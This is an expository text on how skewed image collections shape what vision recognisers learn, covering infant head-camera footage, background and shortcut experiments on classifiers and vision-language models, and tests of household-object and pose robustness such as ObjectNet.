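Most of the detailed counts from such footage come from research on infants, because psychologists want to know what children see while they learn their first words. SAYCam contains head-camera recordings from three children. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the families recorded about two hours a week and were encouraged to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. Random timing stops parents from choosing only the moments that seem worth recording. One child's recordings total 194 hours and span the ages of 6 to 30 months.

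BabyView is larger and sharper, with 868 hours of footage from young children at home (*The BabyView dataset*, 2024). In *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025) took one frame per second from the recordings of 31 children aged 5 to 36 months, about 3.2 million frames in total, and ran an object detector that looked for things named by common early words. A few objects, such as chairs and toys, turned up constantly, while most were rare. Clerkin and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern by hand in 8.5 hours of mealtimes, where a small set of objects made up nearly a third of everything in view.

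People see some objects much more often than others, whereas ImageNet gives its categories roughly equal numbers of pictures. That choice makes sense for training a model to recognise a thousand categories, but it removes any information about how common each object is in everyday life.

*Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same footage to study how the objects looked. The children saw them from unusual angles, in heavy clutter and partly hidden. Many categories, especially animals, appeared most often as depictions rather than as the real thing. These findings are direct evidence that iconic photographs differ from at least one kind of everyday view. Comparing web collections with each other could not have provided that evidence.

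They also compared the footage with canonical photographs of the same categories, using numerical descriptions from neural networks. Objects of the same broad type, such as different foods, resembled one another more in the footage than in the photographs, despite the footage's variety. This is possibly because foods at home share kitchens, plates and tables, which a photograph of an apple on a white background leaves out. If so, canonical photographs remove the clutter that makes an object hard to see, but also some of the evidence about what kind of object it is.

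These counts depend on the detector. In a check on 100 frames, it found 81 percent of the objects that people had marked, and 71 percent of its detections were correct. Detectors usually learn from labelled photographs, so this one may well have missed mugs seen from odd angles more often than mugs in standard views. In that case, the counts understate how much the footage differs from web photographs.

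The number of frames also makes the sample look bigger than it is. Three million frames from 31 children show only a few dozen homes, and the 2025 study found that differences between homes accounted for much of the variation in what the children saw. For estimating how often bedrooms are tidy, the footage is closer to a survey of 31 households than to one of three million rooms. The families had also agreed to put a camera on their child, and they chose when to switch it on. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) describes one way to limit the effect of that choice. Researchers asked parents to record six to eight hours of daily life, told them that everything a child saw was relevant, and stayed out of the home.

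A head camera records roughly where a child is facing, which is close to where the child is looking. The same study cites eye-tracking research in which 80 percent of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. But an infant's view is a poor guide to an adult's. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* reports that faces, ceilings and other large, stable structures often dominate footage from the earliest months of life.

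The viewer's height also affects the angle from which they see an object. A toddler whose eyes are 75 centimetres above the floor sees a mug on a table of the same height exactly from the side, while a standing adult half a metre away looks down at it at almost 60 degrees. If BabyView were the standard for elevation, the low views in product photographs might seem ordinary, although they are ordinary only for someone under a metre tall.

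Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video from adults in nine countries, fits an adult observer better. Its participants are still volunteers, and adults who know that a camera is running can tidy up first. Dataset classification would not show how far such footage differs in content from web photographs, because a classifier would easily recognise the video by its motion blur, lens distortion and resolution. A useful comparison would record the properties in question, such as the elevation from which each mug is seen, how much of it is visible and whether the bed behind it is made, and count them the same way in both collections.

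## The concept a recogniser acquires

A recogniser learns from pictures labelled "boat" and pictures labelled something else, without being given a definition of "boat". After training, it sorts new pictures fairly consistently, and people often call the result its concept of a boat. "Concept" can refer to the set of images the recogniser would label "boat", the features its answers depend on, or the image that would get the highest boat score.

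A recogniser can label every picture in a collection correctly and still score boats higher when they are on water. An invented recogniser, for example, gives a picture two points for a fully visible hull, one point for a half-hidden hull and one point for water, and it answers "boat" at two points or more. If every hull is in full view, it makes no mistakes, because a hull scores at least two and water alone scores one. But the highest-scoring picture shows a fully visible hull on water, so a drawing of the recogniser's ideal boat would include water. Water changes the label of a boat only when the hull is half hidden. Such a boat is labelled "boat" when it is afloat but not when it is on a trailer.

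Each meaning needs a different test. An accuracy score samples the set of images. To find the highest-scoring image, researchers have to generate it. To measure dependence on a feature, they change that feature and leave the rest of the picture alone. For example, *HullProbe* (2026) describes how to replace a vessel's hull with one from another class and check whether a classifier changes its answer. Because the edit leaves seams, the method also swaps in a hull from the same class and subtracts the effect of that swap.

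A recogniser's errors in use depend on the set of images it labels correctly. The other two meanings of "concept" matter mostly because they can suggest which images it will mislabel.

### Several rules can fit

The main argument for expecting a wrong set runs as follows:

1. Training rewards any rule that gives the right labels on the collection.
2. In a skewed collection, several rules do this about equally well.
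3. The learner tends to settle on the easier rule.
4. The recogniser's concept can therefore depart from the category wherever the rules disagree.

A feature that predicts the label within a collection but does not define the category is called a shortcut. Water is a shortcut for recognising boats. Suppose that half the pictures in a collection are of boats, and that water appears in 98 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The rule "water means boat" is then right for 98 percent of the boats and 95 percent of the other scenes, or 96.5 percent overall. In boatyard pictures where only 30 percent of the boats appear with water and everything else is unchanged, its accuracy falls to (30 + 95) / 2 = 62.5 percent. Testing the rule on held-out pictures from the original collection would not reveal this weakness.

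The rule "water means boat" gets 35 of 1,000 training pictures wrong: 10 show boats on dry land and 25 show water without a boat. Only those 35 pictures favour a rule about hulls over the water rule. Hulls come in many shapes, so a half-learned hull rule may well make more mistakes than the water rule. A large network can also memorise the 35 exceptions and get a perfect training score without learning any rule about hulls.

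Even if ease of learning played no part, a recogniser that weighed all the evidence perfectly could miss a boat in a boatyard because it had learned the statistics of its collection correctly. Dry ground appears in 2 percent of the collection's boat pictures and 95 percent of the others, so it counts 47.5 to 1 against a boat. Suppose that the visible part of a hull favours a boat by 20 to 1, and that hull and water are otherwise unrelated. The best answer for this collection is then "not a boat", by more than two to one. In the boatyard, dry ground should count only 95 to 70 against a boat, so the same part of the hull would favour a boat by almost 15 to 1.

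Using a model in a boatyard is a distribution shift, meaning that the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on. This alone does not make the collection biased, because most people rarely visit a boatyard. The collection is biased if more than 2 percent of the boats that people see are out of the water, which seems likely because many spend the winter on trailers and driveways.

### Swapped backgrounds

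Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) showed in *Noise or Signal* that a real collection, ImageNet, contains such rules. (This is not the Xiao who led the work on SUN.) They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. They then trained networks on the backgrounds alone, with the object blanked out or covered by more background. These networks correctly named the category of ordinary pictures 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

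Some of this success came from the gap where the object had been, rather than from the scenery. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 percent on the pictures without objects, apparently because the size of the covered area is a clue to what was there. The rest comes from a real association between places and labels. But a rule that uses only the background is right half of the time, and ordinary networks scored up to 97.6 percent on the same nine categories, so a rule that also uses the object fits ImageNet better. The second premise is therefore too strong for ImageNet as a whole. Backgrounds there seem to add to the evidence from the object, as in the calculation with the half-hidden hull, and seldom replace it.

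Xiao and colleagues measured how much backgrounds contribute by pasting each object onto the background of another picture from the same category, and then onto one from a random category. Both versions contain the same cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects what the background suggests. One network scored 96.3 percent on the original pictures, 89.9 percent with backgrounds from the same category and 75.6 percent with random ones. Pasting therefore lowered its accuracy by about 6 points, and misleading backgrounds lowered it by another 14. Across the five networks they trained on the nine categories, the drop from misleading backgrounds ranged from 13 to 22 points.

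For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background in the set made a network label the image with the background's category. That figure comes from a search for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how often a recogniser fails in practice, and the averages are more useful.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the first premise directly. If training rewards whatever fits, a network should stop relying on backgrounds once they no longer predict the label. They trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, and it scored 15 percent when shown backgrounds alone, barely above chance. It beat a normally trained network by 17.3 points on test pictures with random backgrounds, but did slightly worse on the original pictures, where using the background would have helped.

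### Fingers and dumbbells

Backgrounds are only one kind of shortcut. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a recogniser whose reasons anyone can read off the picture. Their BagNet looks at an image through small square patches, calculates from each patch alone how strongly it suggests each category, and averages the results:

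score of category c = (1/P) Σ e_c(patch p)

where P is the number of patches and e_c is the evidence that a patch provides for c. The arrangement of the patches has no effect. Five loose wheels would therefore count as better evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

This method works surprisingly well on ImageNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2 percent of the picture, the network's top five answers included the correct label 87.6 percent of the time. With 17 × 17 pixels the figure was 80.5 percent, as good as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. These results support the second premise much more strongly than the backgrounds do, because a rule that ignores the overall shape of every object is nearly as accurate as rules that could use it.

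Brendel and Bethge then looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each category. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench hold it up for the camera, so most of ImageNet's tench photographs include hands. The selection function, here the chance that someone photographs a tench, is close to zero while the fish is in the water.

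The same analysis also found many cases where the BagNets used more sensible evidence. They recognised flamingos by their beaks, which led to confusion with storks, and in a picture of a deer they largely ignored the forest. So things that often appear with an object do not always become part of the concept.

Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of a picture, which a BagNet can't, so the BagNet's use of fingers does not prove that ordinary networks use hands in the same way. Still, the two kinds of network seem to work similarly. The largest BagNet's category scores correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, and covering the patches that mattered most to the BagNet also lowered the confidence of VGG-16 and three deeper networks.

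The best-known example of an acquired concept comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started with random noise and changed it gradually to raise a network's score for a chosen label. They also required the image to have statistics like those of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, because the method works poorly otherwise. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached.

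Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have encountered a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they give no count of the training pictures. The images also illustrate only the highest-scoring picture, which is one of the three meanings of "concept". The arm could be like the water in the made-up example, which raises the score of a boat in full view without changing the answer. Finding out whether the arm mattered would require testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack, and the post describes no such test.

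### Which features networks prefer

The premise about ease is the hardest to test. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises the research as showing that networks tend to learn easier features instead of the features that make up the object, when the easier ones are enough for correct answers. But "easier" has to be defined independently of what networks end up learning, or the premise is true by definition and explains nothing.

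A feature can reasonably be called simple if it is visible in a small area. A network has to combine less of the picture to detect a patch of fur than to detect the outline of a cat. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, keeping local detail but destroying the overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people find such pictures very hard to recognise. They also covered separate parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all at once. If a network combines distant parts, the effect of covering them together should differ from the sum of their separate effects. For VGG-16, the two were nearly the same when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

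This shows that a network from 2014 relied on local detail, but not that it would do so if a rule about shape worked equally well. Texture may predict ImageNet's labels better than shape does. A stricter test would train a network on images where both features are equally predictive, then test it on images where they conflict. The premise is plausible but less well supported than the other two. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even a learner that weighs evidence perfectly can go wrong.

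### Tests on current models

Researchers have repeated the background swaps on newer models, with better controls. For *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut eight kinds of object out of COCO photographs and pasted each kind onto eight kinds of background. Li then tested whether forty ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, could pick the right object from the eight. The table gives the average change in accuracy for half of the classifiers, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

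| Object | Clouds | Sky | Sea | Grass | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −5.5 | −36.5 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −0.5 | −21.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −8.0 | −6.2 | −23.7 | −23.9 | −13.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

The aeroplane results suggest that the recogniser uses the background as a shortcut, since its accuracy drops little against the sky but by 51 points against a building. But it does just as well with trucks against clouds, where trucks don't normally appear, so clouds and sky are apparently easy backgrounds for any object. Comparing objects on the same background gives better evidence, because a background that is merely cluttered should be hard for all of them. Buildings reduce accuracy for trucks by only 6.5 points, so clutter can't fully explain the drop for aeroplanes.

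Simple co-occurrence does not fully explain the results either. Li found buildings in 37 percent of COCO's aeroplane pictures, presumably because many planes are at airports, yet buildings did the most harm. However, these classifiers had learned from ImageNet, where the share may differ.

Recognition of dogs hardly suffered. This may be partly because the scoring adds up a classifier's probabilities for all the ImageNet categories that count as a dog. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a classifier that spreads its probability across all categories may end up with "dog" as its answer.

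Object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, fail differently. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects from COCO onto natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, while false alarms fell. In most cases the detectors found nothing there rather than mislabelling the object. On plain colours, misses rose by an average of only 13 percent, though over a larger set of pictures, so cutting the objects out probably caused few of the extra misses on natural backgrounds.

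Zlotnikov and colleagues also graded each background by how strongly it goes with the object. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

log( p(o, c) / (p(o) p(c)) ) / −log p(o, c)

where p(o, c) is the chance that object o and scene c occur together, and p(o) and p(c) are their separate chances. It runs from −1 for pairs that never meet to 1 for pairs that always do. If a familiar background simply helped, detection would improve all the way up the scale. Instead it was best in the middle and worse at both ends, and unedited COCO pictures gave a similar result. A concept made of "object plus usual surroundings" is therefore too simple for detectors.

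The same study rotated objects within their own scenes, which nearly doubled misses and hurt accuracy more than the other three changes in position, size or angle. Collections mostly contain upright objects, and being upright appears to have become part of the concept. Everyday scenes are mostly upright too, so this weakness matters more for recognising a chair on its side than for recognising rooms in general.

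### Models that answer questions

Models that connect images with language have learned from far more varied data, but they also take cues from the surroundings. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports a test of CLIP on single frames from videos edited to combine the people from one clip with the background of another. Given 400 action names to choose from, CLIP picked the action that belonged to the background 15 percent of the time and the one the people were performing 4 percent of the time. A single frame hides most of a movement, which makes the people's action harder to recognise. In frames with a weather forecast background, however, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89 percent of the time, whatever the person was doing. *SpurLens* (2025), an automatic search for misleading cues in models that combine images and text, found that canals act as a cue for gondolas, a real case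 similar to the boat example.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased an object from a photograph, left the objects that usually appear with it in place, and asked 40 open vision-language models whether the erased object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited photograph. A model that answers yes to everything fails both questions equally, so the difference in error measures how much the related objects mislead it.

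This difference predicted errors on unedited photographs. Across 18 of the models, its rank correlation with how often they reported absent objects in COCO pictures was 0.78. Error rates also depended heavily on the source of the pictures, so testing only on COCO would greatly understate the problem. On sets where four in five questions were about an absent object whose usual companions were in the picture, the average error rate was about 8 percent on COCO, but 29 percent on OpenImages and 26 percent on Objects365, two larger collections.

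For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading cues from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. One is an umbrella, which suggests rain even though the person holding it is in visible sunshine. They then generated pictures with each cue and asked 15 models the same questions. OpenAI's o3 answered correctly for 50 percent of these pictures and 85 percent of ordinary ones. The results show that a cue found through one model's errors often misleads others, but the scores are not general failure rates, because the researchers kept only cues that had lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

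Stronger models can also rely on shortcuts. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-drawn scenes of blocks, with questions such as whether a cube would fit through a gap. The shortcut here is to compare widths in the picture, which goes wrong when the cube is nearer than the gap. In randomly arranged scenes, such shortcuts gave the right answer for 82 to 99 percent of statements on four of the five relations tested. In the test, the shortcuts were right exactly half of the time. At low reasoning effort, the models scored 18 to 37 points lower when the shortcut was wrong than when it was right. The drop was 7 to 29 points after excluding two relations whose misleading cases were also hard for other reasons.

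The test concerns spatial relations, not categories, but it can distinguish a faulty concept from a failure to read the picture, which the background swaps cannot. When Dan gave the models the coordinates of the blocks and the definition of each relation, they were right 99 to 100 percent of the time. They could apply the idea of "fits" correctly, but made mistakes working out the layout from the picture. Similarly, a model that misses an aeroplane in front of a building may have a good idea of what an aeroplane is but fail to pick it out.

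### Whether a better learner avoids the problem

If the learner's preferences decide between rules, changing its architecture or first training it on other pictures might lead it to the right one. Some evidence supports this. Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories lost 6 to 14 points when Xiao and colleagues randomised the backgrounds, compared with 13 to 22 for those trained on only the nine broad categories. The most accurate networks also tended to lose less, even though they were better at guessing a category from its background.

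Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but did not find it. Training on finer categories should help, because a model can't use the background to tell one breed of dog from another, but it narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Using more pictures of the same categories made no noticeable difference.

Li's classifiers allow a similar comparison. He used half of them to find the hardest way to match the eight objects with the eight backgrounds, then tested the other half on new photographs. On the hardest matching, the 15 classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet set scored 7.2 points below their average over all combinations, and the five with additional training data scored 4.6 points below theirs. On a further set of photographs, the losses were 7.7 and 3.5 points. Five classifiers are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of a better network. Every classifier that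 passed a check for pasting effects lost some accuracy, so architecture alone did not prevent the loss.

The training method can also affect how robust a network is to changes of background. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train the same kind of network on the same set of about 92 million captioned web pictures. One method produced a network that was more robust to these changes than the other two did.

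Which categories lose accuracy seems to depend less on the model. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports tests of several versions of CLIP on the same 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. Categories that did badly with one version mostly did badly with the others, though one category lost 20 percent of its accuracy in one version and 80 percent in another. This suggests that the data largely determine which shortcuts exist, while the model affects how much it relies on them.

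### What the category is not

A recogniser trained only on pictures of boats could label every training image "boat" and never make a mistake. Pictures without boats, known as negatives, set the boundary of the concept. They also determine which shortcuts work, since water predicts boats only if most negatives contain no water.

Torralba and Efros tested whether the negatives in six collections were representative. For each collection they trained one detector for cars and another for people, using 100 examples of the object and 1,000 negatives. They first tested each detector on its own collection. Then they kept that collection's cars and people but drew the negatives from all six collections, with the total number unchanged so that guessing would score the same. The results for cars, in average precision, were:

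| Source of the cars | Own negatives | Pooled negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 67.6 | 53.8 | −20% |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | −18% |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | −16% |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | +8% |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0% |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | −6% |

The detectors for people showed almost the same pattern, with losses of 15 to 22 percent on SUN, LabelMe and PASCAL. The detectors for those three collections evidently mistook things in pictures from elsewhere for cars or people, because they had not learned to reject such things from their own negatives.

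Torralba and Efros count the other three collections as showing no drop, although MSRC lost 6 percent for cars and 7 percent for people. They credit ImageNet's result to its varied negatives and consider Caltech-101 and MSRC too easy to be affected. ImageNet's scores rose, so its own negatives must have been harder for its detectors than the pooled ones. A collection can therefore do well on this test because its negatives are hard or because its objects are easy to tell from everything else, and the result reflects well on the collection only in the first case.

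Torralba and Efros's experiment shows whether one collection's negatives resemble another's, but not whether all six collections' negatives together are enough for a recogniser to separate a boat from the water under it. They left that harder test for later work.

Their remedy for boats, adding pictures of empty water, would solve only half of the problem, to judge by the invented numbers. Suppose someone adds enough of these pictures that 60 percent of the negatives show water. The rule "water means boat" now scores (98 + 40) / 2 = 69 percent, so training would push the recogniser strongly towards a better rule. But dry ground still appears in only 2 percent of the boat pictures, compared with 40 percent of the others, so it remains 20-to-1 evidence against a boat. Pictures of empty water teach a recogniser that water is not enough to make a boat, but it also needs pictures of boats on land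 to learn that a boat can appear without water.

Models like CLIP get their negatives by chance. Training adjusts the model so that each picture in a large batch matches its own caption better than the other captions, which serve as negatives. Few of them will concern an empty lake, so water in a picture helps the model a lot in picking out the caption about a boat. Of the three methods Kuhn and colleagues compared, the one that did best on backgrounds uses no negatives, while the other two do. The methods differ in other ways too, so the negatives may not be the reason.

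### Learning from a narrow world

Torralba and Efros raise the objection that the algorithms are at fault, not the collections, and they accept part of it. People also learn to see in a narrow environment, with a few rooms, a few streets and many local peculiarities, yet they recognise boats on trailers. But Torralba and Efros reply that the algorithm can't be blamed for everything. If a collection defines a car as the rear of a race car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise the side of a family sedan as a car.

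The reply is convincing in the extreme case where every example shows the rear of a race car. "Car" and "rear of a race car" then fit the examples equally well, so a learner could infer the wider meaning only by using knowledge from elsewhere, such as the fact that solid objects have other sides.

Most skews are milder than this. The invented collection contains ten boats on dry land among its 500, and a learner that fails to use them is partly at fault. The smaller losses of better-trained networks support the same conclusion, because they show that similar pictures need not produce the same degree of dependence on the background. The objection therefore applies more strongly to today's collections than to Caltech-101, which offered few exceptions to learn from.

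The comparison with people is also less favourable to web photographs than it looks. People do use the background, as Xiao and colleagues point out, particularly when an object is blurred or distorted. A child's world is also narrow, but in a different way. The BabyView footage comes from few homes but shows their contents from many odd angles. A toddler may know only four mugs but has seen all of them from many sides, including upside down in the sink. A web collection has thousands of mugs, mostly in one photograph each and from the side that suited the photographer.

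## Failures on ordinary objects and homes

As with the open and furled umbrellas, a recogniser's score can fall only because the mixture of pictures changes. Suppose it names 90 percent of objects correctly in canonical views and 40 percent in other views. On a test where 95 percent of the pictures show canonical views, it scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 percent. In a kitchen where only half of the views are canonical, it scores 65 percent, which is 22.5 points lower, although its accuracy on each kind of view is the same.

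Accuracy can also fall within each kind of view when the objects or backgrounds are unlike any in the training images. If the kitchen's mugs have an odd shape that lowers accuracy to 80 percent on canonical views and 30 percent on the others, the overall score is 55 percent. The mixture of views then accounts for 22.5 of the 32.5 points lost, and the mugs' shape accounts for the other 10. A test has to score each kind of view separately to tell these causes apart.

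The original test also gives developers little reason to fix the weakness. Raising accuracy on the other views from 40 to 80 percent would raise overall accuracy by 20 percentage points in the kitchen but by only 2 on the test.

From about 2018, several research groups looked for such failures in ordinary homes. Most of the models they tested are now old, and later ones do better, so the scores show only how models performed at the time.

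### Household objects in assigned positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, describe a test set that deliberately changes the mixture of images. They paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes and randomly assigned the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), the viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and the object's position (one of 50 rotations).

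Each worker first chose an object from a list of ten. The list described the objects in a few words and had no pictures, so that workers would not look for one that matched an example. The phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation that turned the box to the assigned position. The worker carried the object to the right room, turned it to match and took the photograph. Workers could usually get within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation.

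Barbu and colleagues threw out nearly half of the 95,824 pictures that 5,982 workers sent in. For instance, many workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. But checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so a confusing photograph of a real object could stay. ImageNet's annotators, by contrast, kept a picture only if most of them could see the object in it. The finished set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

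On those 113 categories, six recognisers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same categories. The newer recognisers did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152, a network from 2016, named 29 percent of the objects correctly. Its accuracy was 60 to 80 percent on plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5 percent on plates and pitchers.

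In a small pilot, seven people who were asked to name the objects present in each picture scored around 95 percent. They did not have to guess which object the label referred to. Their mistakes were mostly on pictures that showed an unusual example of the object or a view with too little information to identify it.

ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in some respects, since most of its objects are near the centre of the picture and few are even partly hidden. Its difficulty must therefore come from something else, and Barbu and colleagues attribute it to the three things they controlled.

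### How much the controls explain

To support this, they compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For each kind of object, they ranked the conditions from best to worst, then averaged the scores at each rank across all kinds. The gap between the best and worst averages was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

Ranking creates some of this spread by itself. If four people each toss a coin 41 times, one of them will get the most heads, although the coins are all the same. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, counted an average of 164 pictures in each of the 113 shared categories, or about 41 per room. For a recogniser that is right 29 percent of the time, the standard error of a score on 41 pictures is

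√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 7 points

By chance alone, the best of four such scores would beat the worst by an average of about 2.06 standard errors, or just under 15 points, so chance could produce a gap as large as the one between rooms. Roughly allowing for differences between categories lowers the expected gap to about 13 points, because scores near 0 or 100 percent vary less by chance. For the three viewpoints, with about 55 pictures each, chance would produce a gap of 9 or 10 points.

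The squares of chance differences and real differences add together, so the reported gaps are still consistent with real differences of up to about 8 points between rooms and about 12 between viewpoints. Rotation is harder to judge because each category has only about three pictures per rotation, too few to rank, and the paper mentions no grouping. A simple check would be to rank the conditions on half of the pictures and measure the gap on the other half, so that lucky scores in the first half don't inflate the gap.

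*Objaverse* has the same problem in a stronger form. It compares a recogniser's accuracy on objects in a random orientation with how often the recogniser is right in at least one of 12 orientations, and treats the second figure as a stand-in for accuracy on the canonical view. But a recogniser that was right 30 percent of the time regardless of orientation would get at least one of 12 independent tries right in 98.6 percent of cases.

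Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to its usual level on images from the better conditions alone. One reviewer of the paper, in comments published online by NeurIPS (2019), found this crucial because it seemed to rule out other causes such as lighting. However, the gaps are too small to account for that recovery. Moving from average to best conditions recovers only about half of the difference between worst and best. Even if every gap were real and the three effects added together, the recovery would be about 25 points, well short of the 40 to 45 points lost. The effects could reinforce each other (an upside-down mug might be recognisable in a kitchen but not on a bed), but the published averages don't show whether they do.

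The controls do affect accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also found lower accuracy with pasted backgrounds, in a test that involved no ranking, and other experiments show that rotation hurts recognisers. But ObjectNet's figures can't establish that the controls explain nearly all of the loss.

A second argument comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing recogniser further on new pictures. If the trouble were something incidental, such as the look of phone photographs, a few examples should fix it. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures. Eight pictures of each shared category raised its accuracy from 29 to 39 percent, 16 raised it to 45, and 64 to only 50. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per category had added about 37 points on average.

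This result is evidence against a superficial cause, but it doesn't identify rotation, room or viewpoint as the cause. The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, so any change that those features capture badly would produce the same result. The comparison with other collections is also inexact, because a recogniser already trained on the categories has less to learn from a handful of examples.

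### Cropping to the object

Borji suspected that the recognisers were failing partly because they had to find the object first. ImageNet's pictures mostly show one large object, whereas a photograph taken in a bedroom may include a lamp, a pillow and a phone charger. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared categories and gave six recognisers only the contents of each box.

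Cropping the pictures raised the models' accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and one model's score on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. Borji's code gave lower scores on whole pictures than the original study had reported, so this gain can't simply be added to the published scores. Measured against those scores, cropping recovered 10 to 15 points of the loss. Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if the full 30 points carried over.

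Cropping removes the background, makes the object larger and shows which object the question is about. The change in size probably explains part of cropping's effect. In *Are we done with object recognition?*, a 2017 study of the iCub robot, an operator moved objects back and forth in front of the robot, and the network made most of its errors when the object was far away.

A household robot has to recognise objects without someone first drawing a box around them, so the uncropped score is a better indication of how well it would perform. But a recogniser that answers "plate" for a photograph labelled "banana" is marked wrong even if the banana is on a plate. Some of the 10 to 15 point gap between the cropped and uncropped scores is therefore due to the scoring method rather than to recognition errors.

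While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and a few pictures he thought people would find extremely hard. He gives examples but no counts. These problems limit the score anyone should expect, but the limit can't be low, because people scored about 95 percent in the pilot.

### ObjectNet and everyday life

ObjectNet corrects the skew towards familiar viewpoints but introduces a skew towards unusual orientations. If rotations are spread evenly over all directions, the top of a chair points within 20 degrees of straight up only 3 percent of the time. Barbu and colleagues adjusted nearly upright or nearly horizontal rotations to be exactly upright or horizontal. This raises the share of upright chairs somewhat, but chairs in real homes are almost always upright. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that some objects were in unnatural positions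 or in someone's hand, and that the design did not control clutter or occlusion.

ObjectNet samples a third distribution, different from both the web distribution q and the everyday distribution p, in which unusual positions are far more common than they are under p. A recogniser that loses 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet would therefore not necessarily lose as many in a kitchen. Each picture comes with its assigned room, rotation and viewpoint, so researchers could re-weight the results if they knew how common each combination is in daily life. In one respect, though, the pictures may be easier than everyday scenes, because workers chose where in the room to put the object and could clear a space for it.

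ObjectNet also covers a narrower range of objects than a home contains. It leaves out anything that workers couldn't easily move, such as beds, and anything fragile, dangerous or alive. Rooms appear only as backgrounds, so the dataset can't show whether a recogniser can identify an untidy bedroom.

### Rendered objects in odd poses

Rendering images from three-dimensional models gives complete control over an object's pose. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 such models and kept the 30 most realistic, each matching an ImageNet category found in traffic, such as a school bus or a traffic light. They first rendered each object in 36 views common in ImageNet. The network Inception-v3 named the objects correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent on ImageNet's photographs, so the renderings were evidently realistic enough for the network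 to recognise.

They then rotated each object at random, placed it at random positions within the camera's view and rendered it against a plain grey background. The median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 percent. Brighter or darker lighting made little difference.

The gap between 83 and 3 percent is due to distance as well as rotation. Many of the random pictures showed the object much farther away than the common views did, and most of the network's correct answers came when the object was close. Rotation must still account for a good part of the gap, because the network did far better on balls, which look much the same from every side.

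Alcorn and colleagues also took 100 poses of each object that the network had named correctly and changed one angle or position at a time, trying 100 random values for each. Tipping the object forwards or backwards caused an error in 83 percent of the trials, turning it on its vertical axis in 69 percent, and sliding it sideways in 42 percent. The smallest tip that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees.

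The 8-degree figure is the smallest harmful rotation found in 100 tries, so an object usually has to turn further before the network fails. The starting poses also came from the random search, where correct answers were rare, so many of them may already have been close to the limit of what the network could recognise. A bus seen from the front at street level could probably turn further before the network got it wrong.

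Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified and showed them to AlexNet, an older network. AlexNet got 99.9 percent of them wrong, but this is weak evidence of a shared weakness because it also got 99.67 percent of random poses wrong. Better evidence comes from YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO instead of ImageNet, which failed on 75.5 percent of the poses for the 13 objects common to both collections.

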